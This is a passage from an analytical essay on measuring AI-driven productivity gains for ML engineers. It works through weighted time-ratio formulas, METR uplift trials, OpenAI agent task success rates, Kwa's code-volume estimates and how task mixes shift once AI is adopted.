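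The formula also limits how wrong a trial can be. A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest ratio or higher than its highest, and R can't fall below the share of time spent on work that AI doesn't speed up. If x is 1 and debugging takes 40% of the engineer's time, R is at least 0.40, even if AI does everything else instantly. The median respondent in METR's survey reported a threefold speedup, which needs an R of 0.33. If an engineer with this mix of work reports a threefold speedup, then AI is helping her debug, she is mistaken, or she is describing different tasks from the ones she used to do.

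### Do the ratios carry over?

The example assumes that each r is the same for other people and other codebases, which is doubtful. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* found signs that AI slowed developers more on work they knew well, so a ratio measured on scoped issues with someone who has maintained the project for five years may not apply to an engineer who joined her team last month.

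In METR's later data, the developer seems to matter more than the task. TFD estimates that raising the share of tasks on which developers expected large savings from 0% to 100% would change R by only 0.07, while replacing the average developer with the one who gained most would change it by about 0.18. TFD settled on the threshold for a "large" saving after some experimentation, partly because it produced a bigger gap. Both figures are point estimates without confidence intervals, and noise may account for some of the variation.

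The ratios also change with the AI model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Both groups had AI, so the pilot doesn't provide a value of r for the formula. But if Opus 4.6 had a ratio of 0.90 on that task, Fable 5's would be about 0.50, and that difference would cover more than half of the range I allowed for x. The result comes from a pilot on one task, published as a note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its research posts.

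The value of x may differ between types of research task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, reports that agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs without human help, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds figures from the same update for analysis and research infrastructure.

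A crude rule converts these success rates into time ratios. Suppose an engineer hands every task to an agent, spends a fifth of the task's usual time on instructions and checking, and does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. Then the time ratio r is 0.2 plus the failure rate.

| Type of task | Completed without help | Rough time ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 0.41 |
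| Analysis | 58% | 0.62 |
| Research infrastructure | 43% | 0.77 |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 0.85 |
| Code for running finished models | 25% | 0.95 |

The figures in the right-hand column are probably too high in that a failed attempt often leaves something useful behind. But researchers presumably delegate the tasks they expect agents to manage, which would make the figures too low. Agents did worst at a kind of coding and best at watching runs, so we can't assume that AI helps with code and leaves the operational work to people. However, none of these categories is debugging a run, and noticing that a run has gone wrong is usually easier than finding out why.

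Success rates also go out of date quickly. On tasks of two to four hours, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, which lowers r from 0.97 to 0.74 under the same rule. Some of that rise may not be real progress. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026), OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

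I also doubt the example's other assumption, that the types of task don't affect one another. Suppose AI lets the engineer write her analysis scripts faster, but the scripts contain more mistakes, which she runs into later while debugging. In the example, AI's help with exploratory work saves 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of her total time. If the extra mistakes raise x from 0.9 to 1.2, the extra debugging takes 0.40 × 0.30 = 12%, which cancels the saving.

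Working on several tasks at once causes a different problem, because the weighted sum requires assigning each hour to exactly one type of task. Infobae reports that two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents simultaneously at peak times. An engineer who reads one agent's results while another agent watches a training run can't easily say which type that hour belongs to.

### Does the kind of code matter?

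In a published calculation, Kwa tested how much an estimate of AI's effect on ML staff depends on the kind of code they write. He started from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code, divided coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work, and assumed that AI speeds up low-stakes work much more. His estimate of how much coding agents have raised researchers' output rises from 2.33 to 2.66 times as the low-stakes share of pre-AI coding time falls from 90% to 30%. He thinks shares outside that range are implausible. The assumptions and estimates are Kwa's opinion.

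A 14% difference is small for such a large change in the mix, and its direction is surprising, since more high-stakes code should mean less help from AI. This happens because Kwa holds the eightfold rise fixed, so a smaller share of low-stakes code implies that AI sped up both kinds more. At a 90% low-stakes share, he infers speedups of 9.4 times for low-stakes code and 2.1 times for high-stakes code. At 30%, he infers 44.9 and 3.6 times.

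The ratios measured in a trial don't adjust in this way. Suppose the speedups from the 90% case stay fixed and, as Kwa assumes, coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI doesn't help with the other half. The weighted average R is then 0.57 when 90% of coding is low-stakes and 0.68 when 30% is, so the gain now shrinks from about 1.75 times to 1.46 as the code becomes more serious. Applying a ratio from a trial of simple scripts to a laboratory's training system is therefore likely to overstate the gain.

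Kwa's model is just as sensitive to speedups on non-coding work, for which there is even less trial evidence. In a simpler version with only one kind of code, a 1.3-fold speedup on everything else raises his estimate from 2.83 to 3.22, again about 14%.

His colleague Nate Rush objected to relying so heavily on one metric. He argued that if AI makes code 1.5 times as long and roughly another factor of two comes from code of very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than eight, "and then the argument falls apart". In Kwa's simple version, 2.5 times the code would mean about 1.6 times the output.

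### The mix moves when AI arrives

So far the engineer's task mix has stayed fixed while AI changed her speed. In practice, people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, May 2026) works through the consequences with an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so she finishes four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. She still spends four hours on each activity, and finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

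The tasks a developer did before she had AI would take her six hours with it instead of eight, an uplift of 33% (R = 0.75). The tasks she does with AI would take 12 hours by hand instead of eight, an uplift of 50% (R = 0.67). Both figures are correct. The value of her work rises by an amount between the two, because she benefits from doing more pull requests but wouldn't have thought all of them worth doing by hand.

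The gap widens quickly as AI improves. In METR's more extreme case, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, and the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. Uplift is 67% when measured on the old tasks and 200% on the new tasks, while the value of a day's work rises by 124%.

Cunningham and Whitfill prove this ordering for people who divide their time to produce the most value, assuming that doubling every kind of output doubles the value. METR adds that people must also know how much AI helps with each task, and warns that the order could reverse if they don't. That is a real possibility, because developers in METR's first trial didn't know how much AI helped them. However, in METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the median gain in speed was larger than the median gain in value, which is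 the expected order.

The formula needs different weights for old and new tasks. For old tasks, they are the time shares from before AI. For new tasks, they are the shares that today's work would take by hand, which nobody can observe. If s₁ is the share of her present time that an engineer spends on one type, that work would take s₁/r₁ without AI, so

R for new tasks = 1 / (s₁/r₁ + s₂/r₂ + ...)

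For METR's engineer, this is 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/0.5) = 0.67, as before. A laboratory could therefore use a current timesheet if it had a ratio for each type and kept track of which question it was answering.

The tasks in a trial can also differ from real work within each type. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025), who applied an 80% time saving to the 11% of work, weighted by wages, for which people regularly use Claude. With a fixed mix of tasks, R would be 1 − 0.11 × 0.80 = 0.91, a gain of about 10%. Tamkin and McCrory got about 17% because their method assumes that people do proportionally more of a task as it takes less time. METR thinks this figure is probably too high for old tasks. The 80% comes from the jobs people brought to Claude, and the rest of the work in the same category may be much harder to speed up. An r of 0.60 for "exploratory work" would have the same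 weakness if the trial's developers had listed only the explorations that suit AI.

METR's second trial probably had some of this problem, since developers told METR that they leaned towards tasks that suited AI. A task list written in late 2026 already partly reflects what AI is good at.

The extreme case is what METR calls a Cadillac task, one that a person does only because it takes little effort with AI. *Formal Uplift* reports that one of its two authors began building personal apps that hadn't been worth the effort before Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt.

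One such task can outweigh everything else in the calculation. If x is 0.9, the invented ML engineer's 40 hours of work take 34.8 hours with AI, so R is 0.87. Suppose she then spends one more hour having an agent build a dashboard that would have taken her 40 hours by hand. She has now nominally done 80 hours of work in 35.8 hours, and R is 0.45. That one hour changed R by 0.42, while the whole range of guesses about debugging changed it by 0.28.
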